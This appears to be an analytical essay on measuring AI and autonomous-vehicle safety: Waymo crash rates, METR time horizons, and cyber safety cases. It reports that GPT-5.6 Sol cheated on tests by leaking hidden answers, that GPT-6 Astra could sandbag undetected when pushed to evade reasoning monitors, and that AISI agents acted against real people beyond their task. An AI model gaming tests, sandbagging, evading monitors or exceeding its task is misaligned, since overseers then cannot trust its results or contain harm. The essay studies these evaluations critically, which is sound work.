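The average human crash rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that beating it mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues also caution that having fewer crashes than humans does not make a system "safe". Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are now, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive people can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

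Insurance records help answer the part of the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the gap.

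Impaired and distracted drivers could explain more of Waymo's 82% reduction. If they caused half of all human injury crashes while driving hardly any of the miles, the reduction compared with all other human drivers would shrink to about 64%, which is still large.

Injury figures are harder to interpret when some taxis are empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, nobody was in the car, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%. The IIHS figure of 68% also helps, because it includes crashes without injuries.

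According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations by playing down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo counts any collision with one of its stopped cars, but a stalled taxi that blocked an ambulance without touching anything would not appear in these crash rates.

### What the safety case adds

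Crash records come too late to help decide whether to release new software. Waymo decides under its Safety Framework, which sets approval criteria for each release, and uses its safety case to examine whether that process is adequate. The safety case's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". To support it, the company breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks its evidence against those criteria before deployment. This work covers the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour, and how the company runs the fleet.

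Simulation supplies some of the evidence on deaths that the road record lacks. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Before release, Waymo also compares its software's collision avoidance with that of a modelled driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, a harder standard than the human average.

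Reconstructions of human crashes are less useful for finding failures that only an automated car would have. In 2023 a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, and the car dragged the pedestrian along the road. A library of crashes between human drivers would probably not include a similar case.

For operations, Waymo cites an outside audit of its remote assistance, in which staff give a car information when it meets a confusing situation. Its summary has much less detail on how the company revises the safety case after an incident. That process matters now, given the string of recent recalls that CBT News mentions and a federal investigation into a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Although this crash is only one event among many in the crash statistics, it could defeat a safety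 case's claim that the car can handle school zones, regardless of the average crash rate.

Waymo's summary gives no figures for its acceptance criteria, so an outsider could not use it to check a decision to release. Outsiders can still recalculate the crash rates from public files.

### New software and new cities

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo pools the miles because each version alone would have too few crashes to analyse. As with the Nimrod's flying hours, the pooled record supports a claim about the next version only if that version behaves much like the earlier ones.

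Collecting new road evidence for each release would be slow. On Waymo's baseline, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the zero-failure rule, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better. At its early 2026 rate, the whole fleet would take about four weeks to drive that far, and it would be carrying passengers. For fatal crashes, even the shorter distance of 136 million miles would take eight or nine months. Waymo has to justify each release in its safety case before any of this evidence exists.

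A new city raises the same problem, because the roads and the human baseline both change. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to future locations. According to Infobae, Waymo operates in more than ten cities, about twice as many as its published comparison covers. The company argues that good results after each launch are a reason to trust the process that approved the launch, and so to expect similar results elsewhere. Atlanta's results support this argument, with 87% fewer injury crashes in the shortest record of the five areas, though a city with heavy snow would be a harder test.

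Early figures from a new city can mislead. In the IIHS data, which end in 2024, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers. That figure came from two crashes in roughly half a million miles, and was compatible with a true rate from one-eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

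## METR's time horizon as a research measurement

Miles give researchers a common unit for comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers, but AI researchers have no ready-made unit for a model's capability. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed the "time horizon", which measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks the model can complete.

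METR's researchers introduced the time horizon to make benchmark results meaningful in human terms, but people soon used it for other purposes. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading, and AI companies compete for the longest horizon. METR has also used time horizons when judging whether a new model is dangerous. These uses can require different ways of scoring the same test. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

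### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the answer is right. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours.

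Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step. It adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Automated searches and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, the calculation uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. One way to write the curve is

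P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half.

Suppose the suite has only twelve tasks, three at each of four lengths. With six runs per task, the model gets 18 attempts at each length.

| Human time | Successes in 18 runs | Odds of success |
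|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16 | 8 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 2 to 1 |
| 8 hours | 6 | 1 to 2 |
| 32 hours | 2 | 1 to 8 |

Each time the task gets four times longer, the odds of success fall to a quarter, so k is 1. The chance of success is 50% at four hours, which is halfway between two and eight hours on the logarithmic scale. The time horizon is therefore four hours, although no task in the suite has that length. The same curve gives a one-hour horizon at 80% reliability.

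A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

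### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite in June, before OpenAI released the model, and detected more cheating than it had in any public model tested with the same type of scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

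| How METR counts a cheating run | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper bound of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

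The invented example shows how a small number of runs can have such a large effect. Suppose that in six of the failures on the 8-hour tasks and eight of those on the 32-hour tasks, the model reached the right answer by cheating. If the evaluators count these runs as failures, the horizon is still four hours. If they drop them, the model succeeds in 6 of the 12 remaining runs at eight hours and 2 of the 10 remaining at 32 hours, and the horizon rises to about six hours. If they count them as successes, the model succeeds in 12 of 18 runs at eight hours and 10 of 18 at 32 hours. The fitted curve then falls so gradually that it doesn't reach one half until nearly 50 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite.

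Dropping the runs changes which tasks count, so it is not a neutral choice. For Sol, it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

### Trends, purchases and risks

Studying trends requires scoring every model by the same rule. Since METR normally counts cheating as failure, 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with earlier results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* uses that figure to put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But even a consistent rule can distort a trend, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit for it. If newer models cheat more often, their measured horizons will understate their progress. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions affects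 how often models cheat, so rewording them could change a model's measured horizon even if the model stayed the same.

A company deciding whether to buy access to Sol should also count cheating as failure, but for a different reason. A program that passes its tests by copying the hidden answers is useless to the company. Cheating may even be worse than ordinary failure, because it can go unnoticed. The buyer would therefore want to know the cheating rate as well as the horizon. It would also learn more from the 80% horizon than from the 50% one, since few businesses can use work that is wrong half the time. It would learn still more from a trial on its own tasks.

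For a risk assessor, the same rule can dangerously understate a model's ability. If the assessor wants to argue that a model lacks some ability, a run in which it cheated is poor evidence, because the model might have succeeded honestly had the shortcut been closed. Finding the shortcut can also take skill, which is particularly relevant if the feared harm involves breaking into computers. But 270 hours is not a sound upper limit, since stealing an answer does not show that the model could have worked it out. The assessor should treat the results of these runs as unknown, close the loopholes and test again. Until then, a cautious argument has to allow for at least 40 hours, the upper end of the interval under the standard rule.

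Any report of the result should therefore state the scoring rule. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) proposes a reporting system that traces each score to its benchmark, the part of the benchmark used and the scoring rule, and presents the evidence differently to research and policy readers. The paper found that when several organisations reported results for the same model and measure, the figures differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Sol's three horizons would need even finer labelling, because they share a model, a test and a set of runs.

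### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Even without cheating, someone has to show that the time horizon has construct validity, meaning that it measures what METR claims it does, the ability to carry out long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) gives two reasons for focusing on length. AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, and the time human experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

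That is a theory of what makes a task hard for an AI model. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a test score as evidence of ability relies on a theory, usually unstated, of how ability produces right and wrong answers.

Classical test theory, developed for human testing, treats a score as true ability plus random error, so evaluators can average the answers. Item response theory, also from human testing, gives each question its own difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between that difficulty and the test-taker's ability. Two models with the same number of right answers can receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions they got right. METR's curve closely resembles item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the model's time horizon as the ability. The main difference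 is that item response theory normally estimates difficulty from the test-takers' own results, whereas METR bases it on how long people take and applies it to machines.

Both theories treat mistakes as random noise. Jo and Wilson argue that AI models violate this assumption because their performance shifts systematically with phrasing, settings and context. Cheating is another systematic effect, and a third theory they compare, cognitive diagnostic models, can account for it. This theory represents ability as a set of separate skills and includes a "guess" probability, the chance that someone without the skills gets the right answer by luck or through a shortcut. A cheating run can therefore be treated as a correct answer that is no evidence of the skill in question.

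In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tests METR's theory using results from 26 models on 228 tasks. He estimates from the data how a task's difficulty changes with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, instead of assuming a steady rise. He finds that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

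This matters for anyone who uses the chart to judge how fast AI is progressing. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such judgments need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. The horizon does double steadily in the data, but this does not show that capability doubles at the same rate. This problem affects the models' ranking less.

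### Too few long tasks, and too few timed people

The suite has the least evidence for long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. When METR (2026) introduced the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the rest had estimated times. The new version narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Two of Sol's three figures are above that limit, as is more than half of the interval around the third.

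The times people take to complete tasks are also uncertain, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, reports that including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by 14%. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its average, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

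The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the slope of the trend stays the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, for example because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data. So the measurement seems better suited to tracking a trend, which was its original purpose, than to establishing what any one model can do.

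The trend has become faster. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published a newer measurement in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The one-week figure is second-hand, and it is not directly comparable with Sol's because METR has since added much longer tasks to the suite.

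The update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of two such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

### From test tasks to real work

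These results are relevant to an older criticism, *Against the METR graph*, in which Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because its tasks are unrealistic and its human testers are a small, biased sample. METR accepts part of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job.

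OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough comparison with METR's results, using records of OpenAI's own research work. Agents' estimated success on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. These estimates suggest that agents succeed half the time only on tasks of about three hours or less, far below the working week reported for METR's suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

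Part of the gap between the two sets of figures could arise because their hours are not quite comparable. METR's testers come to each task without any background, as a new employee would, so they may need much longer than someone who already knows the project. Even so, a study of real work is better evidence for a buyer or manager than a long horizon on tidy tasks. Success on real tasks has also been rising quickly, which supports the trend even if the hours should not be taken literally.

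### Using the measurement to judge safety

In its report on Sol, METR also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dealing with severe risks. This is an inability argument, like those that developers make about cyberattacks before a release.

METR had used a time horizon in such an argument before. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and treated the model as a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. That judgment also depended on OpenAI having made no risky changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world.

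Sol's horizon was too uncertain to base the argument on, so METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It inferred from these that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. The safety conclusion also depends on the assumption that those models could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's own figures support this assumption, since even in October its agents failed more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. But the trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because an assessor needs to detect a model that breaks sharply from it.

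The argument also assumes that the testers saw the best Sol could do. That assumption needs its own evidence, because a model might deliberately underperform in tests. METR checked for this when it evaluated GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. With Sol, METR again had access to the model's raw reasoning, but saw the model reason about the test environment and show considerable awareness of its situation.

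Outsiders also have to place some trust in both organisations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Finally, AI can speed up research considerably without making it "fully automated", because people can remain essential to it. METR spent 11 weeks studying this directly in Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment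 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check far less of this estimate than of a time horizon.

A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came closer to the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement than Sol did. According to the system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that Astra met the "High" threshold, one level below Critical. It was the first model at that level that OpenAI had released outside the company.

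## Arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks

METR's case that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research rested on a few scores and a trend. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues set out a complete inability argument, which claims that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, in the Claims, Arguments and Evidence notation. Several of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. The argument is about a hypothetical model, and developers are meant to fill in the details for a real one. Two years later, the strongest models are too capable for such an argument, and OpenAI had to justify releasing GPT-6 Astra in another way.

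### From the top claim to a test score

The top claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet measure the risk reliably enough to compare it with one.

The safety case divides the claim in two. The first part is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. Nobody can test for those in advance, so the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. This second part therefore depends on a company noticing the danger in time and withdrawing a profitable product, rather than on the model's inability. It fails for a model that people can download, since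 nobody can recall the copies.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spend, uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure such as the power supply. The AI model counts as providing uplift only if it raises this person to the level of the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. Developers should test at least the risk models that demand the least ability, because an AI model that can't manage these is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

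The example requires two abilities, finding weaknesses and exploiting them. The developer can't test either on a real power station, so it uses proxy tasks called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to retrieve a hidden string from a practice system. The developer also needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on these challenges without the model. It can then test the model alone, with hints from an evaluator, or in an experiment where people work with it. The case ultimately rests on a modest claim, for instance that the model did not beat the apprentices' score at finding weaknesses in one of these set-ups.

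Test results can establish that last claim, but every step from it back up to the top claim needs more than test results. The doubts in the table come from Goemans and colleagues.

| Inference | What must also be true | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| From a low score to an inability to do the tasks | The testers got the best out of the model, and it was not holding back | Some attackers have better training data than the testers |
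| From one test set-up to every relevant one | The set-ups cover the ways attackers would use the model | A skilled attacker could build an agent that does more than a chatbot |
| From failing the tasks to being no help in a real attack | The tasks and pass marks match real conditions | Testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly |
| From one risk model to all conventional attacks | The developer has found the easiest risk models | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
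| From conventional attacks to all cyber risk | The company would spot novel attacks and respond in time | Harm may spread faster than the company can react |

The fourth inference looks especially weak. It assumes that what is easy for people is easy for a model, but AISI finds that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. A model that is useless to a beginner may also be valuable to a professional who can do the parts it gets wrong. And under the strict definition of uplift, a model that let the same criminals attack ten times as many hospitals would provide none, because nobody would have moved up a tier. Goemans and colleagues leave such increases in volume, along with attacks by AI systems acting on their own, to later research.

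### Getting the best out of a model

The first inference most often fails because of poor elicitation. The amount of effort testers need to put into elicitation depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough for amateurs. For sophisticated attackers, testers should use the best methods known, including better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task done well. They should refine these methods on a separate set of tasks until further changes bring little improvement, then give the records to an independent reviewer.

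Testers must also decide how much computing to pay for. AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on one set of short cyber tasks, so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within this limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. A tester who kept the limit could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability to solve the sixth task reliably.

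A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be able to do this, and expected fine-tuning to expose it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. This does not show that Astra sandbags unprompted. But a developer making an inability argument can no longer assume that its model is unable to sandbag, and needs evidence that it didn't do so during evaluations.

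### What ten failures show

Suppose a model attempts a simulated attack ten times and fails every time. By the zero-failure rule from the section on driverless taxis, the 95% upper limit on its success rate p is given by

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that fails all ten runs could still have a success rate of about 26%. (The shortcut 3/n, which gives 30%, is too rough for so few runs.) At a 26% success rate, someone using the model would have about a 59% chance of at least one success in three attempts.

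Bringing the upper limit on the model's success rate below 1% would take 299 straight failures, and even that might not be reassuring if attempts are cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that the newest model's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168. At that price, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000 and give a model with a 1% success rate a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

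These limits apply only to the model version, prompts, tools and budget used in the test. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they don't correct for poor elicitation.

### How sure to be of the whole argument

A chain of fairly secure steps can still make an insecure argument. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of four claims: the testers elicited the model's full ability, the tasks match real attacks, the risk models are complete, and the company would respond to novel attacks in time. If the four are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all of them hold is

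0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

This leaves a 19% chance that at least one claim is false. The model could still be harmless if a claim is false, so this is not the chance that the model is dangerous. If the claims are not independent, confidence that all four are true could be anywhere from 80%, if no two can be false together, to 95%, if they can only be false together.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the Assurance 2.0 method to try this kind of calculation on a small part of the template. It expands the promise about novel attacks into a claim that the developer could detect one and take the model offline within seven days. That allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. There are then seven probabilities to estimate, covering these stages and the assumptions that link them to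 the evidence and to each other.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues invent confidence values between 60% and 90% for the seven components. Multiplying these gives 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method adds up the chances that each component is false, and since these total 150%, it gives a confidence of zero. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, and the seven components are only a fragment of the case. The second method does not require the components to be independent, because the chance that at least one is false can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless list independence as an assumption of both methods.

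The harder problem is estimating the seven numbers. One is the chance that executives would shut down their own product, and there is no long record of such decisions to estimate it from. The stages may also share a team and a budget, so they could fail together. Every extra claim adds some doubt, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets people adjust the results by hand to compensate, but the adjustments are themselves subjective. Practitioners seem to share these worries. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively.

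A forecasting panel was used to make the estimates less dependent on individual opinion. It consisted of 50 simulated experts, all played by a single small OpenAI model. They gave estimates in up to five rounds and saw a summary of the answers after each. For seven of the eight defeaters in the template, the panel put the chance that the defeater holds at between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a scheming model could get past fine-tuning.

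Repeated runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, but fifty copies of one model could all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues also checked the panel against 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, where it was better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. Those questions had definite outcomes, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a 66% chance that evaluators will bias their choice of tasks under pressure.

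Rough numbers can still help a team decide what to work on. In the invented example, answering the doubt about detection raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while answering the doubt about the shutdown raises it only to 20%. Other things being equal, the team should start with detection, and this would be true even if the figures were fairly inaccurate. Barrett and colleagues recommend the exercise mainly for such improvements, and want people outside the company to search for defeaters too.

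### Models that finish the test

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

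In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. By December, two OpenAI models had also solved Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger protections and no planted way in. AISI gives the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Mathur adds the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

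| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
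| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs goes from about 7% to 65%. That range is too wide to give a good estimate of how often Mythos Preview succeeds, but three successes are enough to refute a claim that the model can't do the task. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved, because a gap that large would appear by chance about 37% of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence.

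Cooling Tower also shows that a failure can be hard to interpret. The range simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, but in April the model got stuck in the sections involving ordinary office computers. AISI therefore said the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A safety case that relied on this failure would have needed replacing within weeks, even though the model's name stayed the same.

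A model's success at a task is firmer evidence than its failure, because one success shows that the model can do the task, while an argument that it can't has to cover every prompt, tool and budget that a realistic attacker might try. Testers must still check that a success is genuine, since the model may have cheated, as Sol did in METR's tests, or seen the answers during training. OpenAI had this concern when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol on it.

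### What a simulated network leaves out

Even a genuine success may not carry over to a real network. AISI's April ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to respond. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems.

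A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. Their success therefore shows what they can do once partly inside, but not whether they could have got in from outside. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

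Other differences made the test harder than a real attack might be. The models had no internet access and no person to guide them, and Haigh noted that many real company networks may be less secure than this one. AISI treats the results as showing the models' minimum abilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its error shows that forecasts of progress can be an unreliable basis for a developer's safety margin.

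Making the tests more realistic can endanger people outside them. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests, because attackers would have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents had used this access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened the controls. Running a test without internet access protects outsiders, but a model's failure is then weaker evidence that it cannot carry out a serious attack, because a real attacker would have the internet.

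AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models help human attackers, although it is the central quantity in Goemans and colleagues' template. Success without human help partly makes up for this, because a person needs little skill to use a model that can carry out most of an attack from a one-line goal.

### From inability to safeguards

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. A model qualifies if it can either develop working attacks, without human help, on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which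 the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and turned them into working attacks. Concluding from those two products that the model could attack "many" systems is also an inference, but a mistake here would only make the company more careful than necessary.

OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to do serious harm. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is mainly a control argument, supported by a trustworthiness argument that the model is unlikely to cause harm of its own accord.

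This change makes the context of use far more important. A model that can't carry out an attack still can't if it is stolen, but someone who steals a capable model may be able to run it without its safeguards. OpenAI's safety case therefore also depends on its security. OpenAI says it encrypts saved versions of Astra and restricts access to them. AISI ran its December tests with the cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the safeguards need to prevent, but not how well they prevent it.

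OpenAI has to guard against people misusing Astra and against the model acting without authorisation. On misuse, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. These tests are deliberately difficult, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. An average refusal rate is also the wrong measure of protection against a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The system card also reports a stricter test, which the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. The attackers in that test played no part in Astra's training, so it is less likely that the model had merely learned to resist familiar tricks.

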